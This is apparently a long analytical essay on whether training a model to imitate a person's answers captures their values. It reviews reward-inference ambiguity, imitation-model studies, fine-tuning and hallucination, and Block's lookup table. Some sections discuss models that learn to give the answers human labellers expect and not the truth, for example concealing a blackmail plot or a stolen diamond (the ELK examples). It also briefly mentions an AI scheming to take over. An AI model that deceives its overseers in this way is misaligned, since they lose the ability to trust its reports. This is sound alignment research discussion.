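Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change what a person prefers. Watching a rational person in more environments can rule out some rival rewards, but it doesn't help here because the known policy already covers those environments. Armstrong and Mindermann regard the result as an instance of David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without extra assumptions.

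### Why the simplest explanation fails

Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. If that worked here, it would rule out the version of Marek who loves deceit. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity K, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it.

Any compatible pair contains the policy, and one short instruction recovers it: apply the planner to the reward. In the other direction, a few lines of code turn the policy into a contrived pair, for example by wrapping it in a planner that ignores its input and adding a reward of zero. If neither step takes more than c bits, then for every compatible pair

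$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(\pi) + c \le K(p, R) + 2c$$

So the account on which Marek wants nothing is at most slightly more complex than the simplest account of him. Reversing both signs also takes only a short instruction, as does reversing them back, so the accounts of an honest Marek and a deceit-loving Marek are almost equally simple.

The sensible account is probably much more complex than the contrived ones, although Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this without proving it. It has to include the size of each of the person's biases. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, so an account of those buyers would have to include such differences. Cultures and individuals also disagree about what counts as rational, so a sensible account contains information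 about whoever is judging as well as about the person. A standard simplicity prior halves a theory's weight for each extra bit, so if the sensible account needs even 1,000 bits more than a contrived one, it gets about 10^301 times less weight. Observation can't make up the difference, because both accounts predict the same behavior.

The result has a loophole because program length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible account of Marek is the single character "0". Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which the basic steps are short, but what makes a language reasonable is an old and open question. Counting running time as well as length doesn't help, because the pair with zero reward runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and reward to be equally complex would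 exclude the three contrived pairs, but it would still allow a hybrid that uses one of them in half of all situations and another in the rest.

### Telling mistakes from preferences

People nevertheless infer each other's values all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a small set of them, with enough data, will be sufficient to infer the rest. A language model is trained on many discussions of people's motives, so it may well have learned the same assumptions. That would explain why it never describes an honest person as someone who loves deceit but fails to act on it. But treating what people write about motives as evidence of motives is itself a normative assumption, though almost everyone would accept it.

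With such an assumption, a program can infer people's goals from both good and bad sequences of actions. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues present one in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. It models people as planners of limited ability who alternate between planning and acting, so it can recognise a goal in an attempt that doesn't reach it. The programmers supplied this model of the planner, which Armstrong and Mindermann say can't be inferred from behaviour.

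In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano imagines a machine with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He calls this the easy version because it removes every practical obstacle, yet he considers it wide open. A more accurate model of the person doesn't help, since even a perfectly accurate one reproduces their mistakes. To do better than the person, a machine needs a model of which parts of their behaviour are mistakes.

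Existing models of human mistakes are very simple. Most add random noise, or assume that people choose at random but are more likely to pick better options. Christiano thinks this is good enough for driving from one place to another but probably not for designing a city. He expects an adequate model of human error to be at least as hard to write as a complete model of human behaviour. A machine can't learn such a model in the usual way, because predictive accuracy doesn't show which parts of a decision reflect the person's values and which are mistakes. There is also no obvious principle for telling them apart. The most principled account of what the brain is optimising may be reproductive success, but that isn't what we want to learn from a person's answers.

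*AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster, makes the same point about people who rate a machine's outputs. Their errors are regular and predictable, so the best predictor of their ratings predicts the errors too. Yudkowsky also claims that training removes a false belief, because it leads to false predictions, but doesn't similarly correct a wrong goal that agrees with the right one on every training case. For an imitator, this difference arises only outside the training data, because the loss treats answers about facts and answers about values alike. Outside that data, maps and flight times will contradict a model that puts Sydney where Canberra should be, but unless someone asks Marek, nothing comparable will contradict a copy that recommends lying to the old man about his dog.

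Looking inside a mind could provide evidence that conduct doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who is playing poker against Bob with a hand that loses only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, either because she wants money and expects to win, judging by the odds, or because she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and expects to lose, judging by his manner. The call is the same either way, but an observer who could read the procedure behind it would know what she wants, provided they also knew what its parts stood for. That is far harder to know in a brain than in a labelled program. A copy trained on her calls has no access to the procedure and needn't work in either way.

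### What people's values are about

Another difficulty would remain even if Marek never made a mistake in pursuing his goals. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues that people value things in their own model of the world, which a machine may not share. He describes an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. One world contains a genocide in an obscure country, hidden from the pictures, so the person ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. When a picture shows a news broadcast of mass graves, the person ranks that world low. The AI may conclude that the person prefers genocides to stay out of the news.

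Statisticians use the term *latent variables* for things that people infer but don't observe directly. These include almost everything people care about, such as whether a smiling stranger is happy. People want the stranger to actually be happy, and their estimate of that happiness is only a guide. But some of the things people care about may not exist. If someone wants ghosts to be happy, a machine with an accurate picture of the world has no ghosts to help. Wentworth describes this as a dilemma, because a machine that adopts the person's picture of the world will make bad predictions, but if it uses its own picture, the person's values may not be defined in it.

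Suppose Marek cares about whether dogs are in pain, but believes that a dog that doesn't whimper isn't, so he advises against painkillers for quiet dogs. A machine that copied his answers would repeat this advice, while one that pursued what he cares about would prescribe painkillers for a quiet dog that was in pain. Pain is real, so a better-informed machine can look for it. But if Marek objected to dressing up a dog because he thought it offended the dog's dignity, the machine would first have to work out whether anything in a dog corresponds to what he means by dignity.

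Wentworth adds that even a perfectly rational person's choices don't show how much they value things those choices can't affect, such as the happiness of people they will never meet. De Font-Reaulx, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, similarly says that people care about much more than their actions can demonstrate, so a machine must predict the rest from a limited sample. Answers have an advantage over actions here, because Marek can say that he cares about strangers. A commenter on Wentworth's post noted that people are used to discovering that something they valued isn't real, and suggested that an AI should learn how people would want it to handle such discoveries. Records of people changing their minds would be useful training data for that.

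Yudkowsky claims that human words expose only the surface of human thought, and that no dataset can contain what lies underneath. He concludes that training a powerful system entirely by imitating human words is hard and probably impossible. He makes an exception for a system powerful enough to contain inner intelligences that work out what humans would say, but he doesn't count that as imitating human thought. Leading chatbots aren't a clean test of his conclusion, because developers also train them by reward.

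His premise is plausible, since Marek may not know why he would lie to the widow, but a model could still learn the reason. It probably affects his other answers too, and a model that has to predict thousands of them may come to represent it. Only causes that never affect any answer are hidden for good. Yudkowsky's exception is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to copy values, because a system that predicts Marek by reasoning about him from the outside may understand his values without sharing them.

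### Block's lookup table

Philosophers debated a similar gap between behaviour and mind long before language models. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), reviews the standard objections to behaviourism, the view that mental states are dispositions to behave. Someone who wants an ice cream will reach for a cone only if they know what it is and have no stronger reason to refuse. Behaviour therefore depends on a combination of mental states, and different combinations can produce the same behaviour. Hilary Putnam imagined people who feel pain but have no disposition to show it. Conversely, a perfect pretender could show pain without feeling any. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about planners and rewards raises a similar problem in mathematical form.

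Block designed a machine to show that something could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without having intelligence. He thought the objections might otherwise not apply to intelligence, because such pretending seems to require it. The machine's programmers list every conversation that fits into an hour of typing and in which one party makes only sensible remarks. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the interrogator's reply, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. To keep the answers consistent, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine would talk as sensibly as she does, yet in his view it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's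 moves to the other.

Block's example is about intelligence, but it also applies to values. Suppose the table contained everything that Ines would type in any hour of conversation. It would give her verdict on the nurse and the man with dementia, and explain it in her words. But nothing in it would consider whether the man had a decision to make, because somebody worked out every line beforehand. If the machine has no thoughts, it presumably has no values either, and the claim that matching all of a person's behaviour leaves nothing out is false. A defender could still make the weaker claim that the table records her values without having any, as a diary does.

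Block considers the objection that no such machine could exist, since an hour's conversation would require an estimated 10^1500 strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine needs only to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. His argument is enough against a definition, but it proves much less about copies that people could build. A network trained on 1,800 of Ines's answers has no stored reply to most questions and must compute one. Block also doesn't require a mind to work as ours does. He says that Martians who behaved like humans but had quite different psychological mechanisms would still be intelligent, unless they produced their behaviour in one of the ways that rule intelligence out.

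### Functional and dispositional replies

Functionalism offers a middle position. As Block explains in *Troubles with Functionalism*, functionalists identify a mental state partly by its causal relations to other mental states, whereas behaviourists consider only sensory inputs and dispositions to act. On this view the lookup table lacks Ines's values because it has no state that functions as they do, for example by combining with the belief that a man can't decide for himself to change the verdict. A trained network might have such a state, and if it did, being made of silicon would not rule out its having values. A functionalist can therefore credit a copy with values, but can't claim that matching answers are enough for having them. Matching answers are evidence of the right inner organisation, and rather good evidence if they are varied and the network is far too small to have memorised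 them.

Behaviourists reply more boldly that there is no difference between the honest Marek and the deceit-loving one. *What Psychological States Are Not* describes a version of their view on which two organisms are in the same psychological state if and only if certain of their behaviours or dispositions to behave are the same. If this is right, Marek's answers leave nothing about his values undetermined. But it also implies that anyone who perfectly pretends to be in pain really is in pain, which few people will accept.

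David Lewis gave a subtler dispositional account in his part of the 1989 symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value*. He held that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. To value a thing is to desire to desire it, and the ideal conditions are those of the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. If Marek longs to comfort the widow but wishes he didn't long to, he doesn't value comforting her in Lewis's sense. His present answer also matters less than the one he would give after vividly imagining both her grief and her discovery of the lie.

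Lewis's account helps the defenders of copying in one respect. Marek's complete input-output function includes what he would say after a month among bereaved pet owners, so a perfect copy could be put through the same month. Ten answers given over lunch don't include that information. Someone also still has to decide that imaginative acquaintance, rather than, say, being well rested, makes conditions ideal. That choice plays the same role as Christiano's model of mistakes, since it determines which of Marek's answers to set aside.

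### When the ambiguity does harm

The best reply to all of these arguments is that a copy doesn't need a reward function. Behavioural cloning copies a person's policy without separating what they want from how well they pursue it. Every combination of the two that fits the policy produces the same answers, so a perfect copy of Marek answers as he would, whether he is kind, mistaken or perverse.

The critics largely concede that imitation can be enough when the goal is only to copy a person. Armstrong and Mindermann say that researchers often prefer learning a reward function to imitating a policy when a machine must outperform people, transfer to new environments or be interpretable. That leaves imitation as an option when the machine need do none of these things. Wentworth exempts purely imitative AI from the pointers problem and says that its troubles come mostly from human shortcomings.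 Christiano complains that an accurate model achieves only mimicry, but mimicry is the goal for someone who wants a copy. These objections therefore don't affect Roko's argument about replacing people with perfect copies.

The ambiguity becomes harmful when someone wants the machine to do better than Marek. Suppose an assistant chooses a planner and a reward to explain his ten answers, then pursues the reward without the planner's flaws. The accounts below all reproduce the ten answers exactly, but they lead to assistants that behave very differently.

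| Account of Marek | What the improved assistant recommends |
|---|---|
| Values honesty, slipped once | Truth to all ten clients |
| Values deceit, nearly always fails to recommend it | Lies to all ten |
| Wants to do exactly what he does | The same as Marek |
| Wants the opposite of what he does | Lies to nine, truth to the widow |
| Wants nothing | No guidance |

Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues showing that, whatever policy the assistant follows, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall. The theorem applies when the assistant has no information about which reward functions are likely. Nobody would build an assistant on the theory that Marek loves deceit, but developers might well mistake his kindness for a slip and build one that would tell the widow her cat suffered.

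Correcting a person's errors carries the same risk on a smaller scale. An atlas is enough to correct Ines's answer about Australia. But changing Marek's tenth answer to "tell the truth" requires deciding whether it was an error, and that can't be determined from the other nine answers.

Even a machine that only tries to copy a person can fail on new kinds of question, because its training data contain only a small part of the person's policy. In the discussion under *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, a post on teaching human values to machines, one participant separated reproducing people's moral verdicts from extending them, since a model that has learned to write the numbers 0 to 20 in binary might not be able to write 33. A third task was to give better answers than the people the model learned from. The participant argued that progress on the easiest task doesn't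 guarantee progress on the others. Marek's ten answers allow a good guess about an eleventh client who has to decide about a tumour, but only a poor guess about the old man at the dog show.

Another participant thought the remedy could be straightforward. The system should find every generalisation that seems reasonable, make up examples where these predict different answers, and keep asking people about those examples until few generalisations remain. The imitator by Cohen and colleagues similarly consults the demonstrator when its candidate models conflict. Marek's case would take two questions, about the dog show and the second cat. No question would rule out the deceit-loving Marek, who answers everything as the honest one does, but a system that only imitates doesn't need to rule him out.

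The first participant objected that people contradict themselves about remote cases and haven't thought about them nearly enough. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of the questions can change how people assess their own values. If Marek has no settled view about the old man's dog, he may recommend lying when that question follows the widow's and telling the truth when it follows the one about the bill.

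## The case that imitation copies how a person sounds

All ten of Marek's answers are in his brisk, jokey style, but only one shows that he would ever recommend a lie. A copy of him would therefore be trained on far more examples of how he talks than of how he weighs kindness against honesty, and it could sound exactly like him but make different judgments. Some critics expect this to be the usual result of imitation, and their best-known evidence comes from attempts to copy a chatbot.

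### Models that sounded like ChatGPT

In 2023, developers were fine-tuning small, freely available models on ChatGPT's output, and several claimed that their models nearly matched ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested that claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*. They trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, much of it from conversations that users had posted online. About 70 paid raters then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They judged about 70% of the best imitator's answers to be at least as good.

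Benchmarks gave a very different result. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. ChatGPT scored 31%.

| Model size | Before imitation | After broad imitation | After imitation on similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| 13 billion | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Broad imitation made the models worse at this test and did not improve their general knowledge, programming or mathematics. Imitating ChatGPT only on questions like those in the test worked much better, with just 6,000 examples.

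The broad imitators had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. Before training, a model produced a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did. After training on 150 million tokens, it did so in 81%, close to the 83% for a second attempt by ChatGPT. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When asked how one machine-learning method improves on another, an imitator gave an opening overview, a numbered list of differences and a closing summary, as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was wrong. Raters who don't know the subject can easily miss such errors.

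Gudibande and colleagues think the imitators failed because they had far less knowledge than ChatGPT and about a thousand times less imitation data than pre-training data. Starting from a larger model helped much more than adding imitation data. If this is right, the result is weak evidence about a copy of Ines built on a leading model today, which was probably trained on more veterinary medicine than she has read.

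The imitation models did pick up one behaviour that looks like a value. Their output became less toxic with more training because they learned to decline requests as ChatGPT does. Gudibande and colleagues count this as part of ChatGPT's style. But declining the right requests takes some ability to recognise what is objectionable, which the models presumably had before they were trained on ChatGPT's output. Imitation may therefore transfer judgements about what to decline more easily than facts, since a model can't state a fact that was never in its training data.

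Later work shows that the loss of factual accuracy is avoidable. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned a model of 1.5 billion parameters on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset built from a stronger model's output. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's preference rate, as scored by a judging model, from 38.8% to 50.5%, but lowered its accuracy on a set of held-back facts from 82% to 79.5%. They also tested self-distillation, which penalises the model for departing too far, in KL divergence, from a frozen snapshot of itself taken early in training. The preference rate then reached 52.3% and factual accuracy rose to 85.2%, though the model still didn't acquire everything the stronger model knew.

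Fine-tuning can also teach content. In another experiment, Kaplan and colleagues trained the same model on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't, and it learned about 95% of the new ones. When they updated only the attention layers, the parts of the network that pass information between words, the model learned to answer in the right format but learned only 1% of the new facts. So whether a model copies only style depends partly on which parameters the trainer updates.

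### Adding a manner or selecting an outlook

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model gets most of its knowledge and abilities from pre-training, and that the training that turns it into an assistant teaches only a style or format for dealing with users (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, 2024). As evidence, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a model called LIMA on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, which was enough to make it a competitive assistant.

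Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, tested whether a base model could imitate the answers of the chat model made from it without any fine-tuning. They used the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. Before each question they placed three example questions with answers and, in one of the most effective versions, a short summary of the chat model's answer. They then measured how many words the two models' answers shared, on a scale from 0 to 1. On open-ended questions, Llama 2's base model scored 0.33, while the chat model's own answers to the same question scored 0.34 against one another. On 434 controversial questions, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36.

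The summaries weaken this evidence, because a model given the gist of an answer might not have produced it unaided. Examples without summaries also brought the answers closer, though less so. Lake and colleagues looked for the closest match among several samples, so they showed that the base model can give the chat model's answers, though it may rarely do so. They also tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters.

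If the hypothesis is true, fine-tuning a model on Ines's answers might add her manner and leave the model's verdicts as they were. Or it might select, from the many outlooks in the pre-training text, one much like hers, so that the copy takes on her verdicts without learning anything new.

Selection needs surprisingly few examples. Suppose a base model has learned two outlooks from its reading, a strict one that it expects in 10% of vets and a lenient one that it expects in the other 90%. A strict vet recommends the truth on 95% of questions and a lenient vet on 60%. If the model then sees ten answers that all recommend the truth, and updates as probability theory requires, the odds in favour of the strict outlook become

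$$\frac{0.1}{0.9}\times\left(\frac{0.95}{0.6}\right)^{10}\approx 11$$

or about 92%. A real network does nothing so tidy, but the calculation shows how ten answers could change a model's verdicts on thousands of other questions. It also shows a limit. If neither outlook would spare the man with dementia, no amount of choosing between them will produce Ines's verdict about him.

The evidence favours the view that fine-tuning selects from what a model can already produce over the view that it adds only manner. Lake and colleagues found that Llama 2's base model mostly answered yes or no to controversial questions such as "Is the gender wage gap a myth?", while the chat model mostly presented both sides. That is a difference in content, although it came from general training as an assistant and not from copying a particular person. Gekhman and colleagues found something similar with facts. A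 model fine-tuned on facts it had sometimes got right later answered 69.9% of questions about such facts correctly, compared with 60.1% for a model fine-tuned on facts it had always got right. The choice of examples changed which existing knowledge the model could use, and they concluded that fine-tuning teaches more than style or format.

### Learning to guess

Ines's answer that Monday's spaniel had an ear infection is based on looking in its ear, while a model trained to give the same answer never saw the dog.

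Suppose that, across many of Ines's records, half the answers are "ear infection", 30% are "stomach upset" and 20% are "broken leg", and nothing in the questions shows which dog had what. The model's loss is lowest, at 1.03, when it gives the three answers in those proportions. A more candid model that answered "I don't know" nine times in ten, and otherwise guessed in the same proportions, would have a loss of 3.33, because Ines had examined every dog and never wrote "I don't know". Training therefore pushes the model towards confident guessing, although every answer it learned from was honest.

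The model can also learn to deny knowledge it has, if Ines writes "I don't know" about a rare parasite that its training data covered. In both cases, Ines accurately reports what she knows, but the model learns to give her answers even though its own knowledge is different.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested whether models learn such blind guesses. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions. The right answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D for subjects familiar to the model, but were always B or C for unfamiliar ones. On familiar test questions, the model favoured the correct letter. The less familiar the question, the closer its predictions came to an even split between B and C, a pattern it had learned from the answers to unfamiliar questions in training.

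In a trivia experiment, Kang and colleagues relabelled the unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", and the model increasingly said this on unfamiliar test questions. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels at random, the model said it about as often whether or not it knew the answer. To teach the model candour, then, the labels have to match the gaps in its knowledge, but Ines's admissions of ignorance match the gaps in her own.

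Training by reward can also encourage guessing. Kang and colleagues gave a model 2 points for a correct answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. A blind guess among four options is then worth

$$0.25 \times 2 - 0.75 \times 3 = -1.75$$

points on average. When declining to answer also cost 3 points, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When declining cost nothing, it declined.

Gekhman and colleagues examined how learning unfamiliar facts affects what a model already knows. They asked a base model, PaLM 2-S, each question many times with different examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. Then they fine-tuned it on different mixtures of known and unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts slowly, and stopping early avoided most of the harm to its existing knowledge. But when they trained it for 50 passes on unknown facts alone, its accuracy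 on the facts it had known best was 55.8%, compared with 95.6% when they stopped early. Learning the locations of unfamiliar places could even cause mistakes about who had founded a company. They took this as a sign that the model had learned to give answers it had no basis for.

Relabelling helped here as well. When half the training facts were unknown to the model, the ordinary model answered every test question and got 43% right. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the unknown answers with "I don't know", the model answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. Out of 100 questions, the model trained on relabelled answers would get about 36 right and 22 wrong, compared with 43 right and 57 wrong for the ordinary model.

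Kaplan and colleagues reproduced the damage to known facts but doubt that a habit of guessing causes it. They taught models which countries invented places were in. Some places had names assembled from those of real cities, such as Bergadena, and others had codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The models had no grounds for either kind of answer, so a general habit of guessing should have done similar harm in both cases. But with a million invented places, accuracy on real places fell by 39 percentage points when the invented ones had city-like names and by at most 4 when they had codes. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that a new fact interferes with stored facts about similar things, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece makes the model more likely to place Milan there too. In the experiment with 8,000 unknown facts, self-distillation cut the drop in accuracy from about 15 points to 2.

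*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews related research from 2025 that fits this explanation. That research found that newly learned answers become more likely even in irrelevant contexts.

Interference explains why models forget facts, but it doesn't account for their blind guesses. Kaplan and colleagues measured the loss of facts that the models had learned, while Kang and colleagues studied questions the models could never answer. Ines's copy never had any information about Monday's spaniel, so self-distillation wouldn't give it grounds for its statements about the dog.

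None of these experiments used moral questions, but many moral judgments also depend on things that only the person saw. Ines may advise one owner to have an old dog put down and another to wait, because she watched the first dog try to stand. If the written questions leave that out, a copy can learn only how often she gives each kind of advice. It would then tell some owners to have their dogs put down and others to wait, sounding as sure as Ines does but without her reasons.

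### Answering honestly and predicting a human's answer

A model that knows more than the person it learned from can fail in another way. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano imagines training an AI on questions that people can answer reliably, in the hope that it will then report everything it knows. An honest model, which puts what it has worked out about the world into words, would fit this training no better than a model that predicts what a human would say and says that. Their answers differ only where the human is wrong.

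In *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, Christiano describes a model that is given several days of video and answers questions about what will happen to Alice. Suppose it infers that somebody will blackmail her in a way that would fool the people who write the training answers. An honest model reports the blackmail when asked, while a predictive one answers that all is well. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* makes the same distinction with a diamond on a pedestal. If a thief takes the diamond but the camera still shows it, a "direct translator" answers that the diamond is gone and a "human simulator" answers that it is still there.

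Christiano argues that training might favour prediction over honesty. A model that understands the world well already understands people, so predicting them may take little extra machinery, whereas an honest model needs rules for putting its own concepts into words. He illustrates this with invented figures of 1,000 bits to specify prediction and 10,000 to specify honesty. A standard simplicity prior would then favour prediction by 2^9,000 to 1.

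His other reason is that people make mistakes, and training favours a model that predicts those mistakes, as it did with Ines's "Sydney". A comment on *A naive alignment strategy* points out that even her correct answers can favour prediction, because there are many correct ways to word an answer and the model has to choose hers. Christiano responded by moving away from training on exact imitation and correcting a model only when its answer is unambiguously worse than another.

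Christiano also suggested adding questions that ordinary labellers get wrong but a careful investigation has answered correctly. A model that predicts the ordinary labellers would then no longer fit the data. But a model could learn to predict the investigators instead, and Christiano's hope that training would still produce an honest model depends on what he calls a "somewhat-heroic set of assumptions". A follow-up written with his help, *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, identifies many problems with the proposal and ways to patch some of them.

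Ines wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, so she is being honest when she says "Sydney". A faithful copy of her should give the same answer. But suppose the copy also books flights for her practice and sends people visiting the Australian government to Canberra. Then it isn't reporting anything it has learned about Australia when it says "Sydney". A copy can therefore match an honest person's answers exactly without being honest.

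This distinction is clear enough when a verdict rests on a factual mistake, as with the operation whose success rate Ines overestimates. A model with access to the true rate could predict either her approval or what she would say if she knew the rate. The distinction is harder to apply to value judgements, because there may be no fact about comforting lies beyond what people think of them.

### Imitative generalisation

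Christiano proposed *imitative generalisation* to get the answers people would give if they had learned from all the data the model has. Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with him at OpenAI, explains it in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, using pictures of dogs as an example.

Suppose that every husky in a set of labelled photographs is standing on snow, but that some huskies in a new set are on grass. A network may learn that a husky is a picture with white pixels at the bottom, since this fits the labelled photographs as well as any description of the dog. People would find that rule absurd. The proposal uses their sense of what is plausible to choose a set of written instructions z, by maximising

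$$\log P_H(z) + \sum_i \log P_H(y_i \mid x_i, z)$$

Here P_H(z) is how plausible people find the instructions z, and P_H(y_i | x_i, z) is the probability they would assign to label y_i for photograph x_i if they followed those instructions. Because nobody could judge millions of candidate instructions, models learn to imitate both kinds of judgement.

If people consider a rule about snow a thousand times less plausible than one about a fluffy, wolf-like dog, the snow rule starts with a score about 6.9 lower. Both rules fit the labelled photographs equally well, so the gap remains. People then use the higher-scoring rule to label a sample of the new photographs, and another model imitates those labels. Unlike an ordinary copy, this model never has to extend a rule to dogs on grass without human guidance.

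For Ines's operation, the instructions would include the true success rate, and the copy would learn from the verdict she gave after reading them. The method might also help with her views on lying. She could say whether she finds "never deceive anyone" or her narrower principle more plausible, but only if someone wrote both down for her.

Barnes calls imitative generalisation more of a research proposal than an algorithm, and its main difficulty is what form the instructions should take. A text containing everything a large model has learned might be far too long for anyone to read, though other AI systems might help people find the relevant parts. Searching for the best text is also slow, because a computer can't improve a paragraph through small numerical adjustments as it can a network's parameters. Some knowledge may also be impossible to put into words. People recognise dogs easily,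 but it is much less clear how they would follow written instructions for predicting how a protein folds.

The instructions could instead be a neural network with notes on what each part detects. The network would do the hard visual work, but the notes might be wrong. If someone labelled the snow detector "husky detector", the network would do just as well on the original photographs. A person might notice that the detector didn't respond to ears, tails or coats, but only if they understood the network well enough to check. Nobody knows whether every network has a description that people can understand.

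Value judgements raise a further problem that no choice of format would remove. Instructions that Ines finds plausible may still mislead her, and a persuasive text could change her values as well as her beliefs. The copy would then imitate verdicts she gave because she had been persuaded by the instructions.

### Copying choices instead of prose

A model trained to match people's choices can't succeed by adopting their tone. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) presents such a model, trained on the choices people made in psychology experiments, and describes it as a foundation model of human cognition. Critics accept that the model predicts choices but dispute how much it reveals about how people make them.

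*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) examines an experiment called the two-step task. In a simplified version, a player chooses between a red door, which usually leads to room A, and a blue door, which usually leads to room B. Suppose the player picks red, happens to end up in room B, and wins a prize there. A player who repeats what worked will pick red again, while one who considers where each door usually leads will pick blue, because it is more likely to lead back to room B. Psychologists call the first approach model-free and the second model-based, and most people's play falls somewhere between the two.

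Centaur's average loss in predicting people's choices on this task is 0.51, compared with 0.69 for guessing evenly between two options. A loss of 0.51 corresponds to a probability of about 0.6 for the choice the person made. When Centaur played the task itself, its runs showed much the same mixture of model-free, model-based and intermediate play as people's do. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* accepts that Centaur reproduces the structure of people's suboptimal behaviour, but objects that it has no explicit mechanism for model-based evaluation of the opening choice.

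That objection is weaker than it looks, because nobody writes explicit mechanisms into a language model, and a network may learn a calculation that no programmer gave it. A more worrying possibility is that Centaur doesn't use the task description at all. People tend to repeat themselves, so a model given a player's earlier choices can often predict the next one from those alone. Changing the instructions can test for this. If the new instructions tell players to lose as many prizes as possible, a model that follows them should start choosing differently, while one that has only learned how answers usually continue will keep making choices that win prizes.

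A copy of Ines needs the same test. It matched her on 195 of the 200 answers the researcher held back. She favoured the truth in all 200, so a program that always recommended the truth, whatever the question, would have matched her every time.

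## The case that an imperfect copy fails in unfamiliar situations

No real model matches a person exactly, so Ines's copy will differ from her somewhere, even if it has learned more than a habit of recommending the truth. Roko's proof about replacing people covers only copies too accurate for any detector to distinguish from the person. Other writers have considered ordinary, slightly inaccurate copies, and some expect small inaccuracies to have large effects when a copy meets something its training didn't cover.

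### The robot that copies best by failing

Christiano thinks a "copycat", a machine that predicts what its user would do and does the same, is more sensible than it first appears. Its main advantage, he explains in Arbital's *Against mimicry*, is that it never does anything the user wouldn't do, so it won't scheme to take over the world unless the user would. He also thinks some common objections have answers. If people are bad at a task, for example, the machine can imitate a person who has help from another AI. But a machine that is better than people at many tasks may still be unable to do a particular task exactly as they do, and it is then unclear what the best imitation would be.

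In his example, a person teaches a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about 3 seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in almost exactly the way the person does. Let q be the robot's probability of failing.

| Outcome | Person | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Stacks in 3 seconds | 0.95 | 0 |
| Stacks in 10 seconds | 0 | 1 − q |
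| Pile collapses | 0.05 | q |

If each has one try, they do the same thing only when both fail, which has a probability of 0.05q. A robot that fails as often as the person matches them in 0.25% of trials, and one that always fails matches them in 5%, the most it can achieve. The KL divergence from the robot to the person also favours failure:

$$D(\text{robot}\,\|\,\text{person}) = q\ln\frac{q}{0.05} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{0}$$

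When q is 1, the second term disappears and the divergence is ln 20, or about 3.0 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For any smaller q, the divergence is infinite, because the robot sometimes stacks slowly and the person never does.

Behavioural cloning measures the divergence in the other direction, from the person to the robot. This divergence is infinite for every value of q, because the robot never stacks in 3 seconds. Suppose the robot could stack that fast in one trial in a thousand. Its average loss on the person's trials would be 6.56 if it failed in all the others, and 6.71 if it failed in 5% of trials and stacked slowly in the rest. Training would still favour failure, because the record contains no slow stacking.

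Christiano adds that always failing makes the robot hardest to distinguish from the person, but this depends on how one measures it. The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between two sets of probabilities, determines how often the best possible judge could tell them apart after one trial. For any q from 0.05 up, it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(0.95 + (1-q) + (q-0.05)\big) = 0.95$$

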